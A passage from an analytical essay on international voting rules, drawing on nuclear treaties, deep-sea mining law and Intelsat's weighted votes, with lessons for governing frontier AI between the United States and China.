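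The 1946 plan would probably have failed even with the veto intact. In the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, the historian David Holloway uses documents from Stalin's files to show that Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, followed the negotiations closely. But Stalin had launched a crash programme in August 1945 to build a bomb, and Holloway doubts that either man thought an agreement possible or even desirable. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up the project.

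American support was also weak. Many officials wanted the bomb to offset the larger Soviet army in Europe, and Zaidi and Dafoe judge that by mid-1946 the administration was negotiating only for propaganda. They call the failure "overdetermined" and doubt that any inspection scheme could have satisfied Washington without looking like a mortal danger to Moscow.

In the inequality from the opening section, the Soviet Union's outside option was a bomb of its own, which it tested in August 1949. Even with a guaranteed veto, and so no chance of being outvoted, it would have gained less by joining than by staying out. The plan's failure is therefore weak evidence that a binding vote drives away a power that would otherwise have joined. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports that writers on AI mostly treat the failure as a caution, including against proposals that lock in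 one country's lead.

### Five states with an exemption

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. This covers the five countries that had tested nuclear weapons by the time governments negotiated the treaty: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. These five may keep their weapons for the time being. Every other party must renounce them and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

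The treaty has 191 parties, including all five states it exempts, although France and China joined only in 1992. Of the other four nuclear-armed states, India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, since they would have had to give up their weapons or their plans for them. North Korea joined, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. On this record, a state that has the weapon seldom joins a treaty that would disarm it, but it may join one that mainly restrains others. The main exception is South Africa, which built a small arsenal, dismantled it and joined in 1991.

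The five nuclear-weapon states also have a veto over changes to the treaty. An amendment needs a majority of all the parties, currently 96, and that majority must include all five. It must also include every other party that sits on the IAEA's Board of Governors at the time, which gives some states without nuclear weapons a temporary veto. Even an approved amendment binds only the states that ratify it. The parties have never amended the treaty.

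The treaty provided for one binding majority vote, to be held twenty-five years after it took effect, on whether to extend it indefinitely or only for a fixed period. This gave states without nuclear weapons their best chance to bargain, since they were by far the larger group and could have made each extension depend on progress in disarmament. In 1995 they gave up that leverage by agreeing, without a formal vote, to an indefinite extension in return for political commitments that included a programme of disarmament and regular reviews.

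### The IAEA board

The IAEA's Board of Governors, which oversees inspections, protects technically advanced states in a different way. The Agency's General Conference, where each member has one vote, elects 22 of the Board's 35 members. The outgoing Board chooses the rest, in practice thirteen, by selecting the ten members most advanced in nuclear technology and then the most advanced state in any region those ten leave out. It usually chooses the same states every year. They include the five nuclear-weapon states but also Japan, Canada and Brazil, which have no nuclear weapons, and India, which never joined the NPT. Newcomers can therefore gain these seats as their technology advances, whereas the NPT's fixed date prevents them from gaining nuclear-weapon status under the treaty.

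No member of the IAEA Board has a veto. Most decisions need a simple majority of the votes cast, but setting the size of the budget needs two thirds. If all 35 members vote, two thirds is 24, so the 22 elected members cannot set a budget without at least two of the technically advanced states. The elected members could pass most other decisions alone. In June 2025 the Board found Iran in breach of its inspection obligations by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions, even though Russia and China voted against.

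Russia and China could accept that defeat partly because only the Security Council, where both have vetoes, can impose sanctions on a state. The Board can judge whether a state has complied, withdraw the Agency's technical help and report the case to the Council. The system that lasted resembles what Gromyko said he could accept in December 1946, with majority votes on inspection and a veto over punishment. The five also found the system easier to accept because inspections apply mainly to other states. They open some of their civilian plants to the Agency voluntarily, and it cannot inspect their weapons programmes.

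### What the other states received

The NPT offered three things to states that renounced nuclear weapons. First, their neighbours would renounce them too, under inspection. Second, the states that renounced them would have access to peaceful nuclear technology. Third, all parties, including the five nuclear-weapon states, promised to negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race and on disarmament, though the treaty set no deadline.

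Most of the complaints concern that last promise. The world's stockpile has fallen from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to a little over 12,000, largely through decisions and agreements by Washington and Moscow rather than votes among NPT members. The president of the General Assembly, Khalilur Rahman, warned in November 2026 that the stockpile is expected to grow again. allAfrica's *'Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer'* (2026) reported that the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons had expired that February, leaving no binding limits for the first time since 1972.

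Members review the treaty every five years and try to adopt a document by consensus. The latest review conference ended in New York on 22 May 2026 without one, the third failure in a row. The United States and Iran caused the final impasse. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) cites diplomats who said the United States insisted on a sentence barring Iran from ever acquiring nuclear weapons. Iran rejected that sentence and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear facilities. The conference's president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, did not put the draft to a decision.

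The five had already weakened that draft considerably. Flatoff and Kimball describe them working together to remove specific disarmament commitments, even while the United States and China were trading accusations about their arsenals. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) lists passages that were lost or weakened, including criticism of growing arsenals, a pledge not to use nuclear weapons first and a successor to the expired treaty. Negotiators also removed or weakened the principle that extending the NPT indefinitely does not imply indefinite possession of the weapons, which was how many states had understood the 1995 bargain.

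Ireland, speaking for a group that also includes Brazil, Egypt, Mexico, New Zealand and South Africa, said it had expected more flexibility from the five nuclear-weapon states. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) also blames the five's resistance to serious talk of disarmament, along with the war in Iran. The other states defeated an American attempt to delete the document's support for the treaty banning nuclear tests, but the whole document then failed, so they gained no new commitment.

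Under the consensus rule, any state at the conference could block the document, but blocking it was worse for the states without nuclear weapons. If nothing passes, the five nuclear-weapon states keep their weapons and the other parties remain bound not to acquire any. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, warned the five that it was wrong to assume others would keep their side of the bargain indefinitely without disarmament.

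Yet only North Korea has announced its withdrawal from the NPT. One likely reason is that most members benefit mainly from each other's commitments not to acquire nuclear weapons. A state that fears its neighbour might build them gains from the treaty even if the five recognised nuclear powers never disarm. This benefit would be much weaker in an AI treaty that exempted the two frontier states, because a non-frontier state worried about an uncontrollable system has more to fear from those two states' companies than from its neighbours.

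### A ban that the possessors boycotted

Supporters of a complete ban responded to the deadlock by going to the General Assembly, where no state has a veto. In October 2016 the Assembly's First Committee voted 123 to 38, with 16 abstentions, to begin negotiations. North Korea was the only nuclear-armed state to vote yes, and none of the nine nuclear-armed states came to the talks. Most American allies also stayed away. The Netherlands was the only NATO member to attend, under pressure from its parliament. On 7 July 2017 the conference adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons by 122 votes to 1, with the Netherlands voting against and Singapore abstaining.

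The United States, Britain and France announced in a joint statement that they would never join the ban. They said it ignored the realities of international security and was incompatible with nuclear deterrence, which they credited with keeping the peace in Europe and North Asia for more than seventy years. Allies that rely on American nuclear protection mostly took the same view. Supporters of the ban reply that deterrence can fail through accident or misjudgement, and that one failure could kill people in many countries that never chose to run the risk.

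A nuclear-armed state that joined would have to agree a timetable for eliminating its weapons and submit it to the other members for approval. At their first meeting, in 2022, the members set a limit of ten years for elimination, with a possible extension. They can adopt amendments by a two-thirds majority, but an amendment binds only the states that ratify it. The nuclear-armed state would have one vote, like every other member, and no veto. Its potential loss in the inequality would be enormous. It loses little by staying out, because the ban's supporters have attached no trade penalties or other sanctions to refusal.

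The ban has 75 parties and 26 further signatories, according to allAfrica. Together they are a majority of the world's states, but none has nuclear weapons or relies on an ally's. Some governments that voted for the ban in 2017 never joined. Sweden, for example, decided against signing in 2019 and joined NATO in 2024, which suggests that it valued American protection more than the ban.

The parties to the ban held their first review conference in New York from 30 November to 4 December 2026. They adopted a political declaration and nine decisions by consensus, according to Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026). Agreement came more easily than at the NPT conference in May, partly because the states with most to lose were absent. Their absence also made it harder to fund help for victims, because the ban makes states that used or tested nuclear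 weapons responsible for assistance, and nearly all of them are outside it. The parties agreed to create a mechanism to help people harmed by nuclear weapons and tests, but they put off a trust fund and did not settle how to pay for long-term help.

### Fifty ratifications or forty-four named states

A treaty's entry-into-force rule, which sets the ratifications the treaty needs before it binds anyone, can contain a hidden veto. The ban needed ratification by any fifty states, so no single state could block it by refusing to ratify. It reached fifty in October 2020 and took effect in January 2021, three and a half years after its adoption.

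The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in 1996, needs ratification by 44 named states to enter into force, all of which had nuclear power or research reactors and had taken part in the negotiations. Britain, China and Russia, among others, did not want to be bound while India and other states close to having a bomb stayed free to test. India objected to being named and blocked the text in the Conference on Disarmament, which works by consensus. Supporters took the treaty to the General Assembly, which adopted it by 158 votes to 3, but the list of 44 remained.

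Nine of the 44 required ratifications are still missing. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed the treaty but not ratified it. India, North Korea and Pakistan have not signed, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. Any one of these nine states can keep the treaty from taking effect for everyone, even though around 178 states have ratified it.

The NPT was something in between. To enter into force, it needed ratification by the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union, and by any forty other states.

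| Treaty | Ratifications required | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | 3 named possessors and any 40 others | In force since 1970; all five exempted states eventually joined |
| Test-ban treaty (1996) | 44 named states | Not in force after thirty years |
| Nuclear ban (2017) | Any 50 states | In force since 2021; no possessor has joined |

The NPT's rule succeeded partly because the treaty required so little of the states it named. A short list would not have helped a treaty that required them to disarm at once. But the test-ban treaty shows how much harm a long list can do. If each of 44 governments independently had a 98 per cent chance of ratifying, the chance of all 44 ratifying would be only about 41 per cent. With three governments, it would be 94 per cent. Real governments influence one another, so these figures only illustrate how quickly the chance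 of full ratification can fall as the list of indispensable states grows.

### Pressure on states outside a treaty

Supporters of the nuclear ban do not expect nuclear-armed states to join soon. They argue that a legal prohibition can stigmatise the weapons, discourage investment in their makers and slowly make keeping them harder to justify. They point to earlier treaties on landmines and cluster munitions, which also began without several major military powers.

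Those treaties do seem to have influenced some outsiders. The United States never joined the 2008 convention against cluster munitions, but Textron, the last American manufacturer of cluster bombs, announced in 2016 that it would stop making them. The company cited falling orders and the difficulty of getting approval for sales abroad. Still, the United States sent cluster munitions from its stocks to Ukraine in 2023. Two years later, the stigma was too weak to keep even some members in the landmine treaty. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland decided to leave because they feared Russia.

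The test-ban treaty may have had more influence, despite never taking effect. Governments had carried out about 2,000 nuclear tests before it opened for signature. Since then only India, Pakistan and North Korea have openly tested, although the United States alleges that China tested secretly in 2020. The treaty's monitoring stations already operate, which makes a test harder to hide. But the Soviet Union carried out its last test in 1990 and the United States in 1992, before the treaty existed, so the treaty may have formalized their restraint as much as caused it.

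Some evidence suggests that the nuclear powers take the ban seriously. In 2016 the United States urged its NATO allies to vote against negotiations, warning that a ban could interfere with nuclear planning even if the nuclear powers did not join. In 2020 it asked governments that had ratified the treaty to withdraw. A government would be unlikely to do this over a treaty it considered harmless. No party withdrew and no NATO member has joined, so the United States protected its alliance but did not stop the ban.

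The nuclear powers' arsenals show no comparable effect. Jiji Press's *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026) reports that the ban's members expressed alarm in December at growing reliance on nuclear deterrence and the modernisation of arsenals. Reliance might have grown even faster without the ban, but nobody has shown this.

The financial evidence is mixed too. In January 2018 ABP, the largest Dutch pension fund, announced it would sell its holdings in makers of nuclear weapons, citing changes in society, including internationally. The Dutch government had voted against the ban six months earlier. The campaign groups PAX and ICAN counted 338 financial institutions with substantial investments in nuclear-weapon producers in 2021 and 287 in a report published in early 2024. But the total investment they counted rose from about $685 billion to about $820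 billion.

Some of the divestment also had older causes. Norway's sovereign wealth fund began excluding makers of nuclear weapons in 2006, eleven years before the ban. European Union disclosure rules for sustainable investment, which took full effect in 2023, require large investors to report holdings in companies tied to landmines, cluster munitions, and chemical and biological weapons, but not nuclear weapons. Many European investors have loosened their limits on defence companies since Russia invaded Ukraine, which makes a strong financial effect less likely for now.

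Financial pressure on companies that build nuclear missiles is also weak because they work for governments, which can pay more if private investors leave. Frontier AI companies depend much more on foreign customers, private capital and chips whose makers rely on suppliers in several countries. States outside the United States and China could therefore put more pressure on AI companies than the ban's members can put on nuclear-weapon makers, but only if they were willing to close their markets or withhold supplies. The ban's members have not tried anything so costly.

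## Deep-sea mining: voting rules rewritten for a state that never joined

The supporters of the nuclear ban wrote it without the nuclear powers and have not changed its terms to attract them. By contrast, developing countries outvoted the United States on the rules for deep-sea mining in 1982, but in 1994 they gave up much of what they had won so that the United States and other industrial countries would join. Most of the others joined, but the United States signed the revised deal and never ratified it. Since 2025 it has been preparing to license mining on its own.

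The minerals lie mostly in polymetallic nodules, potato-sized lumps on the ocean floor that contain nickel, copper, cobalt and manganese. Some of the richest fields are outside any country's waters. In 1982 only a few countries had companies or agencies able to explore them, including the United States, the Soviet Union, France, Japan, West Germany and India. Nobody has yet mined these fields commercially.

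### Who would have decided in 1982

*Part XI* of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which covers the deep seabed, makes the minerals there "the common heritage of mankind". No state may claim them, and members must not recognise claims made outside the treaty. Companies sponsored by a state would apply for contracts to a new International Seabed Authority in Jamaica, which would also have its own mining company, the Enterprise. Each applicant would have to propose an area large enough for two mines, and the Authority would reserve one of the two sites for the Enterprise or for developing countries.

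Countries that mined the same metals on land feared the competition, so Part XI capped seabed nickel production for up to 25 years. The cap equalled the growth in world nickel consumption over the five years before mining began, plus 60 per cent of the growth after that. Suppose the world used a million tonnes at the start and consumption grew by 3 per cent a year. The cap in the first year of mining would have been about 180,000 tonnes. The Enterprise had first claim on 38,000 tonnes, and no other mine could produce more than 46,500, which would have left room for about three other full-size mines worldwide.

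In the Authority's Assembly, every member had one vote, and substantive decisions needed a two-thirds majority. A Council of 36 would take most decisions about mining. Twelve of its seats went to countries with a direct stake in the minerals: four large consumers, four large investors in seabed mining and four exporters. Developing countries with special interests, such as landlocked or very populous ones, had six seats, and the other eighteen were divided among the world's regions.

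Some Council decisions needed a two-thirds majority and others three quarters, so ten of the 36 members could block a decision that needed three quarters. Consumers and investors had eight seats, but at least two of those belonged to socialist Eastern Europe. Western industrial states would therefore have needed at least four more votes from elsewhere on the Council to block a decision. Mining regulations, however, needed consensus, which any member could prevent with a formal objection.

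A more threatening vote could come later. Fifteen years after commercial mining began, a conference would review the whole system. If it reached no agreement within five years, three quarters of the members could adopt amendments, which would bind every member once three quarters had ratified them. With 160 members, 120 could have imposed new terms on the other 40, though not on contracts already in force.

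### The American objections

The Reagan administration stopped negotiating seriously in 1981 while it reviewed the draft treaty. In January 1982 President Reagan announced that the United States would return to the negotiations and named six conditions for supporting the treaty (Reagan Library, 1982). His negotiator, James Malone, explained the conditions to a congressional committee the following month. *Why Did the United States Reject the Convention?*, an account from a University of Hawaii law archive, reproduces his testimony.

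Malone objected that the voting rules would make American access to the seabed depend on competitors and on countries that did not want the minerals produced at all. He wanted states with major economic interests to have a veto over decisions that hurt them and "affirmative influence" on the questions most important to them. A veto alone would not have given the United States that influence, because a state that can only block decisions cannot get its own company a contract.

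He also refused to let amendments take effect without the Senate's consent. Defenders of the draft had argued that a state could withdraw if it disliked an amendment. Malone thought this useless to a country whose companies had already invested heavily under the treaty. The right to withdraw is indeed worth less to a state that would lose its investment by leaving.

The other objections would have applied under any voting rule. Malone said the production cap favoured existing producers over consumers, and he criticised a limit on how many mines one country could operate. The convention also obliged mining companies to sell their technology to the Enterprise on commercial terms if the Enterprise could not buy it on the open market, which Malone called a "forced sale". Companies would have owed $1 million a year from the start of a contract, long before they produced anything. Member states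 also had to help finance the Enterprise's first mine, and the United States expected to be the largest contributor.

Other delegations met some of these demands in the spring of 1982. They reserved a Council seat for the largest consumer of the minerals, in practice the United States, and protected mining companies' existing investments. The Reagan administration was not satisfied and insisted on a vote. On 30 April the conference adopted the convention by 130 votes to 4, with 17 abstentions. Israel, Turkey and Venezuela joined the United States in voting no. The Eastern Europeans abstained because they thought the Americans had received too much. France and Japan, which could both have mined the seabed, voted yes.

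On 9 July Reagan announced that the United States would not sign, noting that the states voting no or abstaining produced more than 60 per cent of the world's output. He listed five problems in a statement also at the Reagan Library (1982). Two concerned votes: the decision-making process and amendments without American approval. The other three were deterrents to mining, technology transfer (together with the possibility that national liberation movements would share in the benefits), and the lack of assured access for future miners.

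Better voting rules might not have changed Reagan's mind. He had written in his diary on 29 June that he would not sign the treaty "even without seabed mining provisions". Two Republican senators, Jim DeMint and David Vitter, quote the entry in their dissent to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Convention on the Law of the Sea* (2007). But in public Reagan praised the rest of the treaty, and in 1983 he told the government to follow its rules on navigation.

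### What changed in 1994

By September 1994, 65 states had ratified the convention, which was due to take effect on 16 November. None was a major industrial country, according to a State Department letter that the Nippon Foundation reproduces. The developing countries were about to control an Authority with hardly anyone to regulate and few rich members to pay for it. The Cold War had ended, many governments had turned towards free markets, and commercial mining looked much further away than it had in the 1970s. The UN Secretary-General had been holding informal talks on a compromise since 1990.

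The UN General Assembly's *Agreement relating to the implementation of Part XI* (1994) overrides the 1982 text wherever the two conflict. It removed the production cap and the forced sale of technology. Member states no longer had to finance the Enterprise, whose first operations, if any, would be joint ventures. Companies would pay the fixed annual fee only once they began production, and the Authority had to keep its other charges within the range that companies paid for mining on land.

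The developing countries kept the principle of common heritage, the reserved sites and a fund to help countries whose metal exports suffered, though the fund would be financed only by miners' payments and donations. They gave up the parts of the 1982 deal that would have brought them technology and money directly.

The Council still has 36 members in the same five groups, but those groups are now the basis for voting chambers. Consumers, investors and exporters each form a chamber of four. The developing countries among the other 24 members form one larger chamber, and industrial countries elected for their region belong to none. The Council first tries to reach consensus. If it can't, a decision on a matter of substance needs two thirds of the votes cast, and a majority in any chamber can block it.

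Suppose all 36 Council members vote on a proposal, with 33 in favour and 3 against. If the three opponents all sit in the investors' four-member chamber, they form a majority there and the proposal fails, despite support from 92 per cent of the Council. If one of them changes sides, the chamber is tied at two against two, so no majority opposes the proposal and it passes by 34 to 2.

A tie has the opposite effect on a company's plan to explore or mine. When the Authority's expert body, the Legal and Technical Commission, recommends a plan, the Council must approve it unless two thirds of the votes cast, including a majority in every chamber, are to reject it. Two investors who support the plan can therefore save it by tying the vote in their chamber, even if the other 34 members want to reject it. The plan is also approved if the Council misses the deadline for deciding, normally 60 days.

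| Vote in one chamber of four | Ordinary proposal | Plan the experts recommend |
|---|---|---|
| 3 for, 1 against | Chamber does not block it | Approved |
| 2 for, 2 against | Chamber does not block it | Approved |
| 1 for, 3 against | Fails | Rejected only if the other chambers and two thirds of the Council agree |

This rule gave investors most of the "affirmative influence" that Malone had asked for. A qualified company now needs only a favourable report from the experts and the support of half of one small chamber, rather than a majority in its favour.

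### A seat, and a veto over money

The Agreement reserves a seat among the consumers for the state that had the largest economy on the day the convention took effect. That state was the United States, and because the date is fixed, China could not take the seat by overtaking it. The seat would not give the United States a veto. To block an ordinary decision, the United States would need the votes of two of the other three consumers, and it could not stop the Council from giving a rival a contract that the experts had recommended.

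A permanent seat gives a state more power on questions that need consensus. The Agreement kept the 1982 rule that the Council cannot adopt mining regulations or approve amendments to Part XI if a Council member formally objects. It also abolished the review conference's power to impose amendments. Three quarters of the Authority's members can still bind the rest by ratifying an amendment, but they can ratify it only if no Council member has formally objected.

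As a separate safeguard, the Assembly and the Council must base financial decisions on the recommendations of a fifteen-member Finance Committee. The five largest contributors have guaranteed seats on it until the Authority can pay its administrative costs without members' contributions. Because the committee decides matters of substance by consensus, any member can block a recommendation. The United States won a similar arrangement over the UN budget in 1986.

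The Senate Foreign Relations Committee concluded in 2007 that any decision creating a substantive obligation for the United States, or costing it money, would need U.S. consent. Senators DeMint and Vitter complained in the same document that the United States would have one vote among 152 countries "and no veto". They were right about the Assembly, but the Assembly can act on mining and money only on the Council's recommendation, and must send the matter back to the Council if it disagrees.

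### Sixty-seven senators

The United States signed the Agreement on 29 July 1994, the day after the General Assembly adopted it, and President Clinton sent it to the Senate with the convention on 7 October. Both treaties took effect without American participation, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Law of the Sea Convention and U.S. Policy* (2006). Under the Constitution, a president can ratify a treaty only with the consent of two thirds of the senators voting, so 34 senators can block ratification if all 100 vote.

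The full Senate has never voted on the Law of the Sea treaty. Jesse Helms, who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee after the 1994 elections, opposed it and held no hearings. The committee recommended it by 19 votes to 0 in February 2004 (Congressional Research Service, 2005), but the Senate took no action. In 2007 the committee approved it again by 17 to 4, and opponents began collecting 34 signatures so that the leadership would not call a vote (The Washington Times, 2007). By July 2012, Rob Portman and Kelly Ayotte had brought the count to 34, despite support for the treaty from the armed forces and the US Chamber of Commerce (AP, *Sea Treaty all but dead, 34 GOP senators oppose*).

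The United States signed an agreement that had chambers and no weighted votes, so the timing doesn't support Forethought's claim that the Authority "failed to get the US on board without weighted voting". The State Department said in a 1994 letter that the agreement met the American objections and gave the country "adequate influence". Republican officials later agreed. A State Department spokesman under George W. Bush wrote in Casey (2007), *Law Of The Sea Convention*, that the 1994 changes had overcome all of Reagan's objections. Votes were part of the quarrel in 1982, and one of Reagan's six conditions asked for a role that reflected "financial contributions", which weighted votes could have provided, but none of the conditions demanded them.

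The senators who stopped the treaty had a wider range of complaints. DeMint and Vitter objected to the voting rules, payments on oil from the outer continental shelf, lawsuits over pollution from land, arbitrators the UN might choose, and possible limits on intelligence gathering. Portman and Ayotte wrote that the treaty's obligations were too broad and ambiguous. Malone, whose demands the 1994 Agreement had largely met, said in 1995 that the United States had refused the treaty mainly over redistribution of wealth, and that the provisions allowing it still stood. A larger share of Council votes would have answered few of these objections.

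The United States also lost little by staying out. It already used the navigation rules, which most governments accept as customary law, and other countries respected its rights in its coastal waters. In the inequality from the opening section, its outside option (X) included most of the benefits of membership (B). The Navy and several presidents thought the remaining benefits justified joining, but they could not persuade two thirds of the Senate.

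### Mining licences outside the Authority

In 1980, while the negotiations continued, Congress passed the Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act, which allows American officials to license mining in international waters. Its text, in Justia's *2017 US Code* (2017), calls the law "transitional" pending a treaty that binds the United States. No such treaty ever took effect for the country, so the law remained in force.

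In April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing officials to speed up offshore mineral licences under this law. The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, applied through its American subsidiary within a week. It had earlier planned to apply to the Seabed Authority, but the Authority still had no rules for commercial mining.

The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which handles the applications, has since moved several forward. In June 2026 a second applicant, Deep Sea Minerals Corp., passed an early review (Schuler, *NOAA Advances Deep Sea Minerals Application in Latest U.S. Seabed Mining Move*, 2026). NOAA has also certified an exploration application from The Metals Company, the first such certification since Trump took office. Conservation groups sued on 30 September, saying the agency had withheld documents the public needed to comment (Center for Biological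 Diversity, *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit*, 2026). On 9 November The Metals Company said it expected a decision on both exploration and commercial mining by mid-December (Marine Technology News, *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month*, 2026).

Later in November, the Trump administration awarded leases covering 31.5 million acres of American federal waters, for which a private company bid $6 million (Tomassoni, 2026, *Trump Administration Awards First-Ever Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Leases*). The Authority has no say in those waters, regardless of which states are members.

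The Authority's own members are divided. More than 40 governments, including Mexico, Brazil and Britain, want a moratorium on mining in international waters until scientists know more about the damage it could do (Center for Biological Diversity's *Nations Meeting in Jamaica Urged to Maintain Deep-Sea Mining Moratorium* (2026)). They are a minority of the Authority's roughly 170 members, but the mining regulations need consensus in the Council, so a single Council member can hold them up. The consensus rule, which would have protected the United States from regulations it disliked, now helps governments that oppose mining.

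The Council met in Jamaica from 13 to 24 July 2026, where it again put off the regulations and extended a disputed exploration contract, according to Eco-Business' *UN regulator delays deep-sea mining rules, extends disputed exploration deal*. dpa-AFX's *Tiefseebergbau* (2026) reported that the Authority's annual session then ended without agreed rules.

The 1994 Agreement provides a remedy for this kind of delay. If a state whose company wants to mine asks for regulations, the Council has two years to finish them. After that, it must consider an application even if the regulations are unfinished. Nauru, a small Pacific state that sponsors a subsidiary of The Metals Company, made such a request in 2021, and the deadline passed in 2023. The company could have tested the remedy, but it sought permission from the United States instead.

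The company has not left the Authority entirely, as two of its subsidiaries hold exploration contracts there, one sponsored by Nauru and the other by Tonga. In July 2025 the Council asked its expert commission to examine whether contractors were breaking their obligations, and both subsidiaries have since sued the Authority. EJIL: Talk!'s *Institutional Discretion, Due Process and the Common Heritage of Humankind* (2026) describes this as the first contentious case before the Seabed Disputes Chamber, the international court for such disputes, and the Chamber's first chance to define the limits of the Authority's discretion.

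The Authority cannot punish the United States, but its members have some leverage over companies. Part XI forbids them to recognise rights to minerals taken outside the system, which could make the metal harder to sell. The Metals Company also relies on Allseas, an offshore contractor headquartered in Switzerland, a member state. If Switzerland and the main buyers of nickel and cobalt enforced the rule, an American licence would be worth much less. None of them has had to decide whether to enforce it, because no company has yet brought up minerals for sale under such a licence.

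### Whom the concessions brought in

The developing countries made large concessions, but the United States, which had complained the loudest, is now preparing to mine outside their system. They may seem to have gained nothing in return. They also made the concessions before the US Senate had acted, so they could not withdraw them when it failed to act.

The record of other countries suggests the opposite. Germany joined in 1994, France and Japan in 1996, and Britain in 1997. Most NATO members joined only after the Agreement, according to the Senate committee, and by October 2007 all of them except Turkey and the United States belonged to both treaties. France and Japan are especially strong evidence, because they voted for the convention in 1982 and signed it but waited fourteen years to ratify, evidently because they objected to the seabed rules.

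Governments had reasons to join besides the voting rules. The same Agreement removed the production cap and the forced sales of technology, and nobody can tell which change persuaded which government. By then no commercial mine was in prospect, so a government that joined stood to lose little from a bad decision in the Council, and it gained a firmer legal basis for its coastal waters. The chambers have never had to protect a company with a working mine from a hostile majority, so their success in attracting members is weak evidence that they would keep a member after a damaging defeat.

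For the same reason, the developing countries lost less than they appeared to. They gave up a share in profits that no one has yet made. In return, they got an Authority that most industrial countries recognise and help to pay for, which seems a reasonable exchange even though the United States never joined.

Whether through wisdom or luck, the negotiators also wrote an entry-into-force rule that did not require US ratification. The Agreement needed forty ratifications, including seven from a list of countries that had pioneered seabed exploration, and at least five of those seven had to be developed countries. Enough other pioneers were available that the Senate's inaction could not block the Agreement, whereas missing ratifications have kept the nuclear test ban treaty from entering into force. AI has only two frontier states, and a threshold regime could not make up for the absence of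 one by recruiting countries such as Germany or Japan.

The chambers would also work differently with so few members. If the United States and China formed a chamber, a majority would require both, so neither could block a new limit alone. Under the rule for mining plans, however, either could get a training run approved if an expert body had recommended it, even if every other member voted against it. An American president might well accept the second rule, but if it took the form of a treaty, it would still need 67 votes in a full Senate.

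## Votes by weight: the satellite organisation Intelsat and the International Monetary Fund

The United States did not insist on weighted votes for the seabed, although it already held them in two organisations it had helped to found. In Intelsat, which ran the first worldwide system of communications satellites, the United States began with 61 per cent of the votes in 1964 and accepted a cap of 40 per cent in 1973. In the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments short of foreign currency, the US share of the votes has fallen by about half since the 1940s, but the country has always kept a veto over the most important decisions.

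### A system the United States could have built alone

In the early 1960s the United States clearly led in communications satellites. In 1962 Congress created a private company, the Communications Satellite Corporation (Comsat), to set up a global system with other countries. Comsat raised $200 million from investors and had ordered its first satellite before any other government signed up. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), which considers Intelsat as a model for a joint project to build very advanced AI, finds that other countries put no serious pressure on Washington to share.

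The US government wanted a quick success in the space race and influence in developing countries, and simply imposing a system would have brought it less of both. It also expected the telephone company AT&T to build its own network otherwise, using satellites in lower orbits that needed expensive ground stations. That network would have mainly served the profitable traffic between the United States and Europe. The United States also needed some help from other states, because foreign governments had to permit ground stations on their territory and radio frequencies were allocated by an international body in which each state had one vote.

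The United States had a good outside option, but much of the benefit of membership depended on other countries taking part. The US State Department's *Position Paper for the United States Delegation* (1964) also judged that American bargaining power "may well be at its peak during the early years". It predicted that the Europeans would let Comsat manage the first system only if they got assurances about the permanent one.

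European governments had considered threatening to build a rival satellite system but lacked the technology. They improved their position by bargaining together. Comsat wanted to deal with them one at a time, and Abram Chayes, the State Department's legal adviser, tried to arrange this. In March 1964 Chayes reported in *Memorandum From the Legal Adviser (Chayes) to the Under Secretary of State* that the governments had refused and that Comsat might now realise bilateral talks were impossible.

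### 61 votes plus 12.5

Intelsat's founders signed an interim agreement in August 1964 and promised to negotiate a permanent one later. Each member's quota set its share of the costs and its number of votes. *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (Her Majesty's Stationery Office, 1966) gives the United States 61.0 of the 100 votes, Britain 8.4, and France and West Germany 6.1 each.

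Intelsat's quotas came from estimates of international telephone traffic. According to Forethought, the estimates also counted domestic calls over more than 2,000 kilometres, which raised the American share because of Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico. Soviet officials objected in June 1964 that the United States would get majority control through a measure that largely ignored television. The US State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in Switzerland to the Department of State* records the American reply that the country that pioneered the technology would inevitably have the main influence in the early years. The Soviet Union stayed out and later set up a small rival, Intersputnik.

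Ordinary decisions needed a majority of the votes cast, so the United States could pass them alone. Fourteen kinds of decision, including budgets, large contracts, launches and the type of satellite, needed the largest member's votes plus 12.5 more, or 73.5 in all. The other members had only 39 votes in total, so they could not pass any of these decisions without the United States. But the United States needed some European support, because Canada, Australia and Japan together had only 8.5 votes.

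If the members had not agreed after 60 days, the extra votes required for some of these decisions fell from 12.5 to 8.5, which was what those three countries held together. The Europeans, with 30.5 votes, could therefore delay a launch but could not stop it if the three sided with the United States.

The agreement also protected the American veto against new members. Countries that joined later could together hold at most 17 per cent of the original quotas, and the founders' shares would shrink in proportion to make room. The American share could therefore fall no lower than 83 per cent of 61 per cent, or about 50.6 per cent.

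Smaller members were also protected. They could leave on three months' notice after paying their share of existing commitments, and no member had to contribute to costs above the original $200 million estimate. An outvoted member might get a satellite it disliked, but its possible losses were limited. Forethought reports that in practice the members took most decisions unanimously.

### Why Washington gave up its veto

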